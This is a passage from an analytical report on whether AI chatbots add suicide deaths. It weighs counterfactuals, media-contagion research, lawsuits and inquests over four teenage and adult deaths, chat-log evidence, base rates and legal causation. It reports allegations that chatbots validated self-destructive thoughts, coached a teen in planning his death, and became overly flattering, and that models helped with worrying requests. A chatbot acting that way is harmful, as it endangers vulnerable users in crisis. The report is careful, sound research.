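A chatbot that gives someone information about a method adds a death only if the person would not have died by another method and would not have found the same information elsewhere. Suppose 100 people die after learning about a method from a chatbot. If 80 of them would not have died by another method, and 90 would have found the information anyway, about 8 of the deaths are additional, provided the two are unrelated. The evidence from Taiwan helps to estimate how many people would not have died by another method, but not how many would have found the information anyway, because news coverage there reached almost everyone at once.

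There is good reason to think that a large share of people would have found the information without a chatbot. Paul and colleagues cite a study which found that the availability of information about methods on English-language websites tripled between 2007 and 2014. Pirkis, Blood and colleagues describe interviews with 22 survivors of nearly fatal attempts, eight of whom had used information from the internet. They had found it on ordinary websites rather than ones dedicated to suicide, so removing any single source might have changed little.

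Online information seems to play a part more often when the method is unfamiliar. When Gunnell, Bennewith and colleagues read 593 coroners' reports on suicides in the UK in 2005, only nine (1.5%) mentioned the internet. *Regional Changes* cites a later English study of people who died by the method publicised in Hong Kong, which found that more than a third had learned about it online. Internet use had grown between the two studies, and coroners record only what investigators look for, but the difference is large. It suggests that a source of information matters most when it introduces people to a method they had not considered.

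A chatbot could reduce the work of finding and understanding information. *Suicide and the internet* (Biddle, Donovan and colleagues, 2008) cites research showing that most people type short, broad searches and rarely look past the first page of results. Someone in a crisis that lasts an hour or two may therefore not find information that is publicly available. The spread of the publicised method in Asia fits this. It took off in Hong Kong in 1999 and in Taiwan, where people could read Hong Kong's news in the same script, in 2001, but not until 2003 in Japan and 2008 in South Korea. People in Japan and South Korea could have had the reports translated, but few seem to have learned of the method until their own media covered it. The materials were also less common in those two countries, so language may explain only part of the delay. A chatbot can answer in the user's language even if the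 original source is in another.

The effort of finding a method can also bring a person into contact with someone who notices the danger. Pirkis, Blood and colleagues describe a patient in a secure psychiatric hospital who asked the library for *Final Exit*. The librarian told the clinical staff, who found that he was suicidal and treated him successfully. A search engine doesn't provide that contact. A chatbot might detect the danger and refer the person to help, or it might answer the question. Tests of chatbots can measure how often each happens, but not what the person would have found otherwise.

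Chatbot replies tailored to someone's circumstances could remove difficulties that would otherwise have stopped them from harming themselves, or make an appeal to seek help more persuasive. The evidence from older media is thin and indirect. Pirkis, Blood and colleagues describe an Austrian experiment with 112 students, in which researchers varied how closely the subject of a news story about coping with a suicidal crisis resembled the reader. The resemblance made no difference to the students' automatic associations between themselves and death. Those associations are only an indirect measure of behaviour, and a story about someone similar is much less personal than a reply to what the reader has just written.

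The closest comparison for a chatbot exchange that continues over days or weeks is online conversation between people. Case reports describe suicide pacts formed in chat rooms, several involving a dominant older person and a more vulnerable younger one. These cases suggest that sustained contact can matter, but they have no comparison group. Pirkis, Blood and colleagues also report that people with more exposure to suicide-related material online show more suicidal behaviour, and they count this as support for a causal effect. However, people in greater distress are likely to spend more time looking for such material, which could produce the same pattern. Some of the studies they reviewed followed people over time, which establishes that the exposure came before the behaviour, but distress may have come before both.

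## News, fiction and the deaths of peers

A report of a suicide can influence people even if they already know of the method. They may identify with the person who died, or come to see suicide as a more normal response to problems like their own. The sociologist Émile Durkheim accepted in 1897 that some people imitate suicides. But he thought imitation was too weak to affect national rates and only hastened deaths that would soon have happened anyway.

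### Front-page suicides and the test for a later dip

Phillips (1974), in *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, tested Durkheim's view with 35 suicides that the *New York Times* had reported on its front page between 1947 and 1967. He compared the number of US suicides in the month of each story with the average for the same month a year earlier and a year later, which accounts for the season and any steady trend. If a story appeared late in a month, he used the following month instead. In November 1965, for example, when two of the stories appeared, 1,710 people died by suicide, 58 more than the average of 1,652 for November 1964 and November 1966.

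Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of 33 comparisons. If the stories had no effect, this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Over the month of each story and the month after, there were 2,034 more suicides than expected, about 58 per story.

Some or all of the extra people who die by suicide after a story might have died soon afterwards anyway. To test for this, researchers have to keep counting suicides after the rise has ended. Suppose that 1,500 suicides are expected each month, and 1,600 people die in the month after a story. If all 100 extra deaths were brought forward from the next two months, those months will have 2,900 suicides between them instead of the usual 3,000. If none were brought forward, they will have 3,000. If they have 2,960, then 40 deaths were brought forward and 60 were additional. When A deaths are additional and B are brought forward,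 the running total of extra deaths rises to A + B, then falls to A once everyone in B would have died. If the total returns to zero, the story changed only the timing of deaths.

Phillips found no dip in suicides in the following months, and concluded that the stories had not simply brought deaths forward by a month or two. But the test can only detect a dip that is large compared with the chance variation in suicides. The 33 differences that Phillips lists have a standard deviation of about 70 deaths. If months vary independently, chance could move the total for all the stories by about 1,100 deaths in either direction over two months. If all 2,034 extra deaths had been brought forward, the dip would stand out against that variation, but a dip half as large might not. Over a whole year, the chance variation grows to about 2,700 deaths, enough to hide even the full dip of 2,034.

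Phillips accepted that the deaths might have happened within a few years anyway, or that the stories might have hastened some and caused others. A single count of later deaths cannot show which is true. Only about 7% of people who survived a suicide attempt eventually died by suicide, which makes it less likely that the deaths would have happened anyway, although these survivors may differ from people who died after a front-page story.

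*Imitative Suicides*, by Bollen and Phillips, later confirmed the timing of the rise with daily figures. US suicides rose after television news stories and not before them, and the effect probably lasted no more than ten days. The rise was also larger after stories that got more publicity. Suicides exceeded the expected number by about 25 when the *New York Daily News* left a story off its front page, and by 198 after Marilyn Monroe's death, the only story it kept there for four days. In Britain, suicides rose by an average of 13.5% after the two deaths that the *Daily Mirror* put on its front page, but fell by 2.7% after those it did not.

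Phillips also considered whether grief could explain the rise. If it did, he reasoned, suicides should rise even more after the death of a president. They rose after five of eight presidents' deaths and fell after three, as chance would often produce. But eight deaths are too few to separate grief from imitation. Across all eight, suicides in his figures were 2.2% above the expected number, close to the 2.6% after the front-page suicides. Most of the presidential excess comes from January 1919, just after the First World War, and January 1933, near the worst of the Depression.

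Hittner later reanalysed data from two classic studies, controlling for the expected number of suicides, and found partial support for the effect. Researchers call it the Werther effect, after a Goethe novel said to have prompted imitation in the 1770s.

### Celebrity deaths and everyday reporting

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies of news coverage and based its main estimates on the 20 with a lower risk of bias.

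| Type of reporting | Outcome | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 14 |
| A celebrity's method | Suicides by that method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 11 |
| General reporting | All suicides, per extra article | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 5 |

The 13% rise in total suicides is evidence that the 30% rise in the second row doesn't come only from people who would have died anyway copying the celebrity's method. The two figures also give a rough estimate of the change in deaths by other methods. If the celebrity's method accounted for a quarter of suicides, a 30% rise in it would raise the total by only 7.5%, so deaths by other methods would have had to rise by about 7% for the total to rise by 13%. They would have fallen only if the celebrity's method accounted for more than 43% of suicides. The calculation is rough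 because the two figures come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that coverage influences more than the choice of method.

The results are much weaker evidence about time displacement. The studies followed suicides for at most two months, and typically for 28 days, because the reviewers excluded longer follow-ups as beyond the usual period for imitation. If the extra deaths had all been brought forward from the next month, suicides in that month would have been about 13% below normal. If they had been brought forward from the next 12 months, monthly suicides would have been only about 1% below normal, a drop few studies could detect.

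The 13% estimate may also be too high. Studies with small or uncertain results seemed to be missing from the literature, as often happens when researchers or journals prefer to publish clear findings. Three of the 14 studies were about the actor Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowered the estimate to 10%. Suicides rose by 17% in studies of entertainers but by only 8% in studies of other public figures, some of them regional politicians whom much of the public would not have known.

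Ordinary coverage could still be harmful, despite the finding for general reporting. The ratio is for one extra article; for ten, the same estimate implies a 2% rise in suicides, with an interval from a 3% fall to an 8% rise. Most of these studies looked only at the next few days, and they counted every article that mentioned suicide, so stories about recovery could have offset harmful ones. Daniel Romer and two colleagues did find an effect of media attention over four months in six American cities. They attributed 21 deaths to it, or 2.5% of the cities' suicides, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Coverage that Kills*.

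### 13 Reasons Why

The evidence on fiction is weaker. Phillips reported that suicides in daytime television serials led to real deaths, but he had the wrong date for eight of the 13 episodes, and a more precise analysis found no effect. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found only two studies of suicide deaths with a moderate rather than serious risk of bias. Both concerned *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a 17-year-old girl's suicide that Netflix released on 31 March 2017.

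*Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) analysed monthly US suicides from 2013 to 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate in April 2017 was 29% higher than the season and earlier trend would predict (95% interval 9% to 53%). There was no significant rise among adults, and no change in homicides, which a general increase in social or economic stress might also have affected. An estimated 195 more young people died by suicide between April and December than forecast.

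Their interval for that number, 168 to 222, is too narrow. It matches the chance variation in a count of 195 deaths, but the 195 is the difference between the forecast and the actual count, which was about 1,346 young people in those nine months. Chance variation in the larger count alone would give an interval from about 123 to 267, and any error in the forecast would widen it.

Suicides stayed above the forecast for most of the year, with no later dip. That would normally be evidence that the deaths had not just been brought forward, but a forecast that was too low would produce the same pattern. Romer (2020) argued in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* that the forecast was too low. Suicide among young men had been rising since 2008, and among those aged 15 to 19 it rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. The 195 extra deaths put the total 17% above the forecast, so a faster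 underlying rise could account for nearly all of them.

Romer fitted a curved trend to the same monthly data, removed it, and then looked at April. In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019), a team led by Niederkrotenthaler had analysed deaths among people aged 10 to 19 separately, with data going back to 1999.

| Analysis | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues, April | 35% rise (12% to 64%) | 15% rise (−11% to 50%) |
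| Romer, April | 0.17 more per 100,000 (0.01 to 0.34) | 0.07 more per 100,000 (−0.01 to 0.16) |
| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, April to June | 12% rise (3% to 22%) | 22% rise (7% to 36%) |

Bridge and Romer give similar estimates for boys in April. The average monthly rate for boys before the show was 0.47 per 100,000, so Romer's estimate is also a rise of more than a third. But he found an equally large rise in March, when the series had been out for no more than a day, and no significant increase in the three months after the release. He concluded that something else had probably raised suicide among boys in both months.

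Bridge and colleagues replied in *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* that Netflix had shown trailers throughout March, and that Romer had confirmed the April rise while ignoring seasonal variation. They added that a boy in the series attempts suicide, which gives male viewers someone to identify with. Romer (2020) answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* that trailers were very unlikely to have as large an effect as the series. He said that Google searches about suicide had not risen noticeably before 6 April, and that discussion of the show on Twitter increased sharply only in April. He also argued that Bridge's forecasting method could project only a straight-line trend, while the rise in suicide among boys was accelerating.

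Romer is right about March. If the rise was just as large before the release, April's figure is poor evidence that the series caused it. His case against a longer effect is weaker, because he estimated the trend from all 60 months, including the nine after the release. Any lasting effect of the show would have become part of the trend he removed. The 20% rise in 2017 could also include an effect of the show, since three quarters of that year came after the release. Bridge's forecast has the opposite weakness, because an accelerating trend could look like an effect of the show.

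The third analysis is inconclusive. It estimated 94 extra deaths from April to June (39 to 150), with a larger proportional rise among girls, as one would expect from a story about a girl. The rise came mainly from a method other than the one in the series, so if the show caused it, viewers were mostly not copying the method they saw. But Romer notes that this analysis, too, showed an unusually high number of deaths among young men in March. The show may have added deaths, most plausibly among girls, but 195 is not a reliable estimate of how many. Weekly figures could show whether the March rise had ended before the release.

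National counts also measure only the net effect, and surveys suggest that the show helped some viewers and harmed others. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey of more than 21,000 Facebook users who liked the series, most of them Brazilian. Among those who already had suicidal thoughts, 59% said they had fewer after watching and 16.5% said they had more. People who like a show are probably more inclined to say it helped them. Romer and colleagues followed American viewers of the second season and found that vulnerable people who watched all of it were less suicidal afterwards than those who had not watched. Those who stopped partway did worse, but they may have stopped because they were already feeling worse.

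### The death of a schoolmate

A peer's suicide is a more personal exposure than a television series. A quarter of American students have experienced one by age 17, according to *Teen Suicide and the Outcomes of Surviving Peers* (Cuddy, Currie and colleagues, 2026). Friends' influence on each other is hard to study because people tend to choose friends like themselves. Phillips mentions research from the 1960s in which people who had attempted suicide often had suicidal friends. The friends might have influenced each other, or distressed people might have sought each other out.

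Cuddy and colleagues found that a peer's death by self-harm raised the probability of a self-harm diagnosis among students by nearly 50%. They used linked official records from South Carolina to compare the change in diagnoses among students who lost a peer with the change among similar students who did not. This comparison removes stable differences between the groups and trends that affect both. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the share of students with a diagnosis rose from 1.0% to 1.8% among those who lost a peer and from 1.0% to 1.2% among the others. Without the death, the first group would presumably have reached 1.2% too, so the effect would be 0.6 percentage points, or a 50% rise.

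The distress of losing a schoolmate, whatever the cause, might lead some students to harm themselves. So Cuddy and colleagues also looked at deaths from assault and transport accidents, which are also sudden, disrupt a school and leave students grieving. If grief or shock explained the rise, self-harm should have risen by a similar amount after these deaths, but it did not. The increase therefore seems to depend on how the peer died, as contagion would predict. Phillips attempted the same comparison with the deaths of presidents, but Cuddy and colleagues studied students who had lost someone from their own lives.

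The comparison does not rule out two other explanations. The same bullying or hardship might have affected both the student who died and others at the school, whereas a car crash usually has no such shared cause. Adults may also watch students more closely after a suicide and notice self-harm they would otherwise have missed, which would raise the number of diagnoses even if self-harm did not increase. But diagnoses could understate the effect on some students. Those with no earlier mental health diagnosis did not seek more care after a peer's death, but they committed more felonies.

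The study measured self-harm, so it does not show that a peer's suicide leads to more deaths. It is still the best evidence among these studies that learning of another person's suicide can add harm, because it compares exposed people with similar unexposed people.

### Stories about surviving a crisis

The Papageno effect is a fall in suicide after stories about people who cope with a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of another way to get what he wants. The term comes from a 2010 study of Austrian newspapers by Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues. Suicide rates tended to fall after reports about people who had thought of suicide but had not acted on it, and to rise after repeated reports of the same suicide. These associations do not prove that the stories saved lives, because newspapers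 may print more hopeful stories when suicide is falling for other reasons.

*Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012) reviewed 56 articles and found that protective effects had received less attention than harmful ones. The best-known recent example of a protective effect is a 2017 song by the American rapper Logic, named after the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the US crisis line now reached on 988. The lyrics follow a suicidal caller's conversation with someone at the Lifeline. According to NHPR's *Logic's song '1-800-273-8255'* (2021), the Lifeline's director, John Draper, noticed a high volume of calls soon after the release and took the data to researchers.

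*Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255"* (Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues, 2021) compared daily Lifeline calls and suicides with the numbers predicted from earlier patterns. During the 34 days when the song had the most public attention, after its release and after Logic performed it at two televised award ceremonies, the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9% (interval 4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5% (interval 0.8% to 10.1%, or 36 to 453 deaths).

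The rise in calls is convincing, although some people may have dialled the number only because it was the title of a hit song. The fall in suicides is much less certain, and the extra calls can hardly explain all of it. That would require about one in every 40 extra calls to prevent a death that would otherwise have happened within those few weeks. This rate seems far too high, since only about 7% of people treated after an attempt go on to die by suicide over many years. At the lower end of the interval for the fall in suicides, the required rate is one in 275. The song could also have led people to talk to friends or family, or some of the fall could be chance.

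The question of timing also applies to prevention. If the song only delayed deaths by a month, suicides would still fall by the same amount during the 34 days, then rise. If suicidal crises are often brief, many people who got through one would not later die by suicide, but the 34-day figure cannot show how many. *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides*, from the US suicide prevention organisation SPRC, calls the study well designed but says it doesn't establish cause.

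The evidence for protection, like the evidence for harm, rests on brief changes in national figures after a burst of publicity and doesn't show who was affected. A story's effect seems to depend on what it shows. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, quoted in the American Psychiatric Association's *Study Asks*, recommend stories about seeking help that feature "coping and mastery of crises" and show no potentially lethal actions.

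### How a private conversation differs

The larger rise after entertainers' deaths suggests that people respond to someone they know and admire, and the South Carolina results suggest that a schoolmate's death has an influence that other losses do not. In both cases, people learn that a real person who was like them, or whom they looked up to, died by suicide. That example seems to be part of what makes coverage of a suicide dangerous. A chatbot that calls suicide reasonable doesn't provide one, so its influence should be weaker in this respect.

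Other differences could make a chatbot's effect on each person much larger than a news story's. A news story reaches millions of people who are in no danger, so its average effect is tiny. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 2.6 extra suicides per million people in the month after a celebrity's death. People who tell a chatbot that they want to die are at far higher risk than the average newspaper reader and may be in crisis, so a harmful or helpful reply is more likely to change what happens. Because their risk is already high, more of the deaths that follow such conversations would have happened anyway.

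The length of exposure probably matters too. Phillips found more deaths when a story stayed on the front page for longer, and a conversation with a chatbot can go on for months. Because the chatbot responds to what a person writes, it can reinforce their own reasons for wanting to die, or question those reasons and suggest someone to call. Users' accounts of being helped by a chatbot have the same problem as surveys of people who liked *13 Reasons Why*.

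Crisis lines are a closer comparison, because they also offer a private conversation that responds to the caller. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviews nine studies of them, all of which found less suicidal distress after the call. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the call, because people tend to call when they feel worst, and strong suicidal feelings often ease within a few hours. Human counsellors can also judge how serious the danger is, which may be part of why the calls help.

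When a harmful story is public, other people can respond to it. Suicide prevention groups criticised Netflix's series as soon as it was released, parents and teachers could discuss it with teenagers, and the company later strengthened its warnings. Bridge and colleagues suggest that the attention to prevention may have reduced some of the harm. A harmful exchange with a chatbot stays private unless the user shares it or the company detects it. But a company that detects a problem can change how its chatbot replies to everyone, while a newspaper cannot withdraw a story that people have already read.

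Chatbot conversations also have no release date. Researchers could look for a rise in suicides after a front-page story or a new series because millions of people saw it within days. Chatbot conversations happen every day and affect different people at different times, so even a substantial number of added deaths might not produce a sudden rise in monthly suicide figures.

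## Deaths linked to chatbots in courts, inquests and news reports

National suicide figures may never show a clear effect of private conversations with chatbots, so most of the public evidence comes from individual deaths. Court files, inquests and saved conversations describe some of these deaths in detail. But to decide whether a chatbot added a death, we also need to know what the person would have done without it.

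### Four deaths

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died in Florida in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app on which chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out her account in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a May ruling on whether the suit could go ahead. At that stage a judge must treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the order does not establish them. Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app and withdrew from his family. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Setzer was exchanging messages until moments before he died with a character he felt he loved.

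The company argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech barred the suit. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier cases blaming a song and a fantasy game for suicides. The judge let most of the claims proceed. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026, on terms that were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. The case settled before any trial on whether the app caused his death.

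Adam Raine, aged 16, died in California in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, sought to displace his family, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and coached him in planning his death (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Its lawyers wrote that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else (Claims Journal, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*).

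In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a judge was in place to manage them (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Not all of them concern deaths. Of the eight that the plaintiffs' lawyers described in their motion, five are wrongful-death claims (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August the new judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

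Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire in England, died in May 2025. An inquest in Winchester the next year heard that he had asked ChatGPT about suicide a few hours before he died, according to a Guardian report carried by Patient Safety Learning. His parents told the court they had not known he was struggling, according to *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, a summary of the hearing by the news aggregator Particle. Police said that ChatGPT had prompted him to seek help but had also answered his questions. OpenAI said it was improving the chatbot's ability to detect distress. The inquest recorded his death as suicide. English inquests establish who died and how, and cannot decide whether a company is liable.

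Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how, months later, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. She had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her parents, closest friend or therapist. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, and nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, refuse harmful requests and direct people to help. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue.

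### Reading the conversation logs

A conversation log dates every message, so it can show who first raised the subject of suicide and how the chatbot's replies changed over weeks or months. It is less reliable as evidence of what happened before the first message. OpenAI's point that Raine's suicidal thoughts began years earlier rests on what he told ChatGPT. He may well have been right, but he was describing his past while in distress. The company's filing also cites messages in which he said that people had ignored his cries for help, but the log can't prove that they did.

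Logs also need to be read in full. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of the conversations without enough context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and later said that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. Even a complete log can be summarized in different ways. According to the complaint, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI says ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times. Both counts can be correct, and they may overlap, since a message recommending a suicide crisis line also mentions suicide.

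Chat logs are often most useful for showing missed chances to help, because a clinician can read the reply to someone who disclosed a plan and judge whether it was adequate. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care. By that standard, recommending a phone number to Rottenberg was not enough. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines also allege in their complaint that the company had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

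These failures are much weaker evidence about what would have happened with no chatbot than about what would have happened with a safer one. Even when the comparison is with a safer chatbot, a missed chance to help doesn't prove that the death was preventable, because some people die despite skilled help.

Without ChatGPT, Rottenberg might have confided in her therapist, who could have acted, or she might have told nobody. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a literature review which found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. Concealment was therefore common long before chatbots, so it is quite plausible that she would have told nobody. Her mother's view could still be correct, since confiding in a chatbot may relieve just enough distress to make it easier to hide the rest. The 1,800 pages can't settle this,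 because they record only what happened when she had the chatbot.

Another problem is that the logs people read are almost all from users who died or came to serious harm. Suppose that 30% of the logs of people who died contain a reply encouraging suicide. If the share is also 30% among equally suicidal people who survived, there is no sign that such replies affected who died. If it is only 3%, the replies probably had a large effect on who died. Companies hold the logs needed for this comparison, but courts and coroners rarely have a reason to examine the conversations of people who lived.

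The four deaths also involved versions of chatbots from 2024 and early 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has since simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis. It found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. Most still helped with some worrying requests when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes while also recommending support. If chatbots add deaths by encouraging suicide, the older cases may overstate the danger of current ones.

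### News coverage and a support group's survey

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles from September 2025 to January 2026. The articles covered 36 separate cases of suicide, psychosis or other psychiatric crises. Of the 61 articles with a recorded type of evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on family testimony and seven on lawsuits. Only one relied on police or medical documents.

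The figure of one in 61 counts articles rather than deaths, and several articles often covered the same death. The other accounts were not necessarily false, and police or medical records may have existed in those cases too. A chat log is better evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but a medical record might show an earlier attempt, a recent change of treatment or a long illness, which are the facts most relevant to whether the person would have died anyway. More than half of the articles (38 of 71) did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four noted any alternative explanation.

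Most journalists avoided claiming more than they knew. Of the 61 articles, 33 described the chatbot's role as "alleged", 14 used "contributed to", and five used "caused". The selection of cases is a bigger problem than the wording. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues searched for terms such as "ChatGPT suicide", which would find few stories about people whom a chatbot had helped. They say the percentages describe news coverage and cannot be used to estimate risk.

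The coverage could also add deaths through contagion, as coverage of celebrity suicides seems to. Only 18 of the 71 articles included crisis resources, and the researchers classed 29 headlines as alarmist.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, September 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted to a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Ninety-five came from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians coded 102 of the reports as describing apparent delusions, 11 as mentioning suicidal thoughts, and four as describing a death by suicide.

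All four deaths were reported by other people, whose reports contain less information about earlier illness than users' own reports do. A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 55% of users' own reports but only 9% of the others, probably mainly because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. The 9% therefore does not show that most of these people had been well until they used a chatbot.

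The clinicians agreed perfectly on which reports described a suicide, but only moderately on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm (0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). If trained raters reading the same short account often disagree about encouragement, a count of "deaths after encouragement" will depend heavily on who counts.

In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that April that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. The update could explain the timing, but Morrin and colleagues note that growing use alone might explain it. Recent events would also have been fresh in people's minds, since they submitted reports from August 2025 onward. The researchers call their results an early warning signal and say that they provide no estimate of how common such harm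 is and no evidence that chatbots caused it. The form asked people to report harm, so the reports cannot be used to count people whom chatbots kept alive.

### How many users would die with no effect at all

The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 14,000 a week. If a tenth of them used a chatbot, and chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 1,400 chatbot users would still die by suicide each week.

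Altman made almost the same calculation in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in September 2025. He started from 15,000 suicides a week, supposed that a tenth of the world was talking to ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500 suicides a week among its users. But he drew a different lesson, saying that these people had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and that it had probably not saved their lives. He was comparing ChatGPT with a better chatbot that could have prevented some of these deaths.

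A tenth is only a round number, and chatbot users are not a random sample of people. They may be younger or wealthier than average, while lonely and distressed people may be more likely to use chatbots heavily. The true number could therefore be well above or below 1,400, but it would still be far larger than the number of cases in the news. Over the roughly 18 weeks in which the articles Chung and colleagues studied appeared, the calculation gives about 25,000 deaths among users, compared with 36 publicised cases, not all of them fatal.

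So the fact that someone used a chatbot before dying is not by itself evidence that the chatbot contributed. But the base rate doesn't show that the publicised deaths would have happened anyway either, because families and lawyers picked these cases from the 25,000 largely for what the chatbot had written. For a death that followed months of encouragement, the relevant base rate is how many deaths we would expect among equally suicidal people who received the same encouragement, if it had no effect. Nobody has published that number. The small number of publicised cases is not reassuring, because most families never see the conversations. Rottenberg's parents learned of hers only because a friend asked to look at her laptop.

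OpenAI's figures give a closer estimate of the size of the group at risk. The company estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR applied this rate to 900 million weekly users, which gives 1.35 million people. OpenAI has to infer intent from text, so the figure will include some people who were not in danger and miss others who hid their intent.

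Even if all 1,400 users who die in a week had disclosed a plan or intent to ChatGPT that week, about 999 in 1,000 of the 1.35 million people who did so would survive the week. A single log, however alarming, is therefore a poor guide to whether the user will die. But even a modest effect on this group would matter a great deal. If chatbots raised or lowered the group's risk by 10%, the change would be about 140 deaths a week, or some 7,000 a year. That is about 1% of all suicides in the world, a change that could easily go unnoticed in national figures. The real number would probably be lower, because this estimate assumes that every user who died had disclosed their intent.

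### "More likely than not"

To win damages, an American family generally has to prove that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the death. Under California's standard jury instruction, the conduct must be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct normally does not qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it.

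The counterfactual a jury must consider depends on the legal claim. Garcia argued, among other things, that Character.AI had failed to warn parents. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the judge let this claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app and sought other help if she had known its dangers. A jury would compare what happened with what would have happened if she had been warned or, in a design claim like the Raines', if the chatbot had been safer. Neither claim requires a jury to decide what would have happened without chatbots.

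When the harm is a disease that also occurs without the exposure, some courts turn to statistics. They start from the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar people without the exposure. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people would die in a year without an exposure and 15 die with it. The relative risk is 1.5. Five of the 15 deaths are in excess of what was expected, so the probability that the exposure caused any one of them is put at 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. In general, the probability of causation is

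(RR − 1) ÷ RR.

A relative risk of 2 corresponds to a 50% probability that the exposure caused the harm, and a relative risk of 3 corresponds to 67%. Some courts therefore treat causation as more likely than not when the relative risk is above 2.

The formula has a flaw that is easy to see with the A additional deaths, D displaced deaths and P prevented deaths from the start of the report. With the chatbot, A + D people die. Without it, D + P people would have died. The relative risk is (A + D) ÷ (D + P), and the formula becomes

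(A − P) ÷ (A + D).

But the share of linked deaths that are additional is A ÷ (A + D). The two are equal only if the chatbot prevents no deaths. The first two rows of this table use the two earlier examples.

| Additional (A) | Displaced (D) | Prevented (P) | Relative risk | Formula | Share really additional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 0.77 | −30% | 20% |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 2.0 | 50% | 60% |
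| 60 | 40 | 0 | 2.5 | 60% | 60% |

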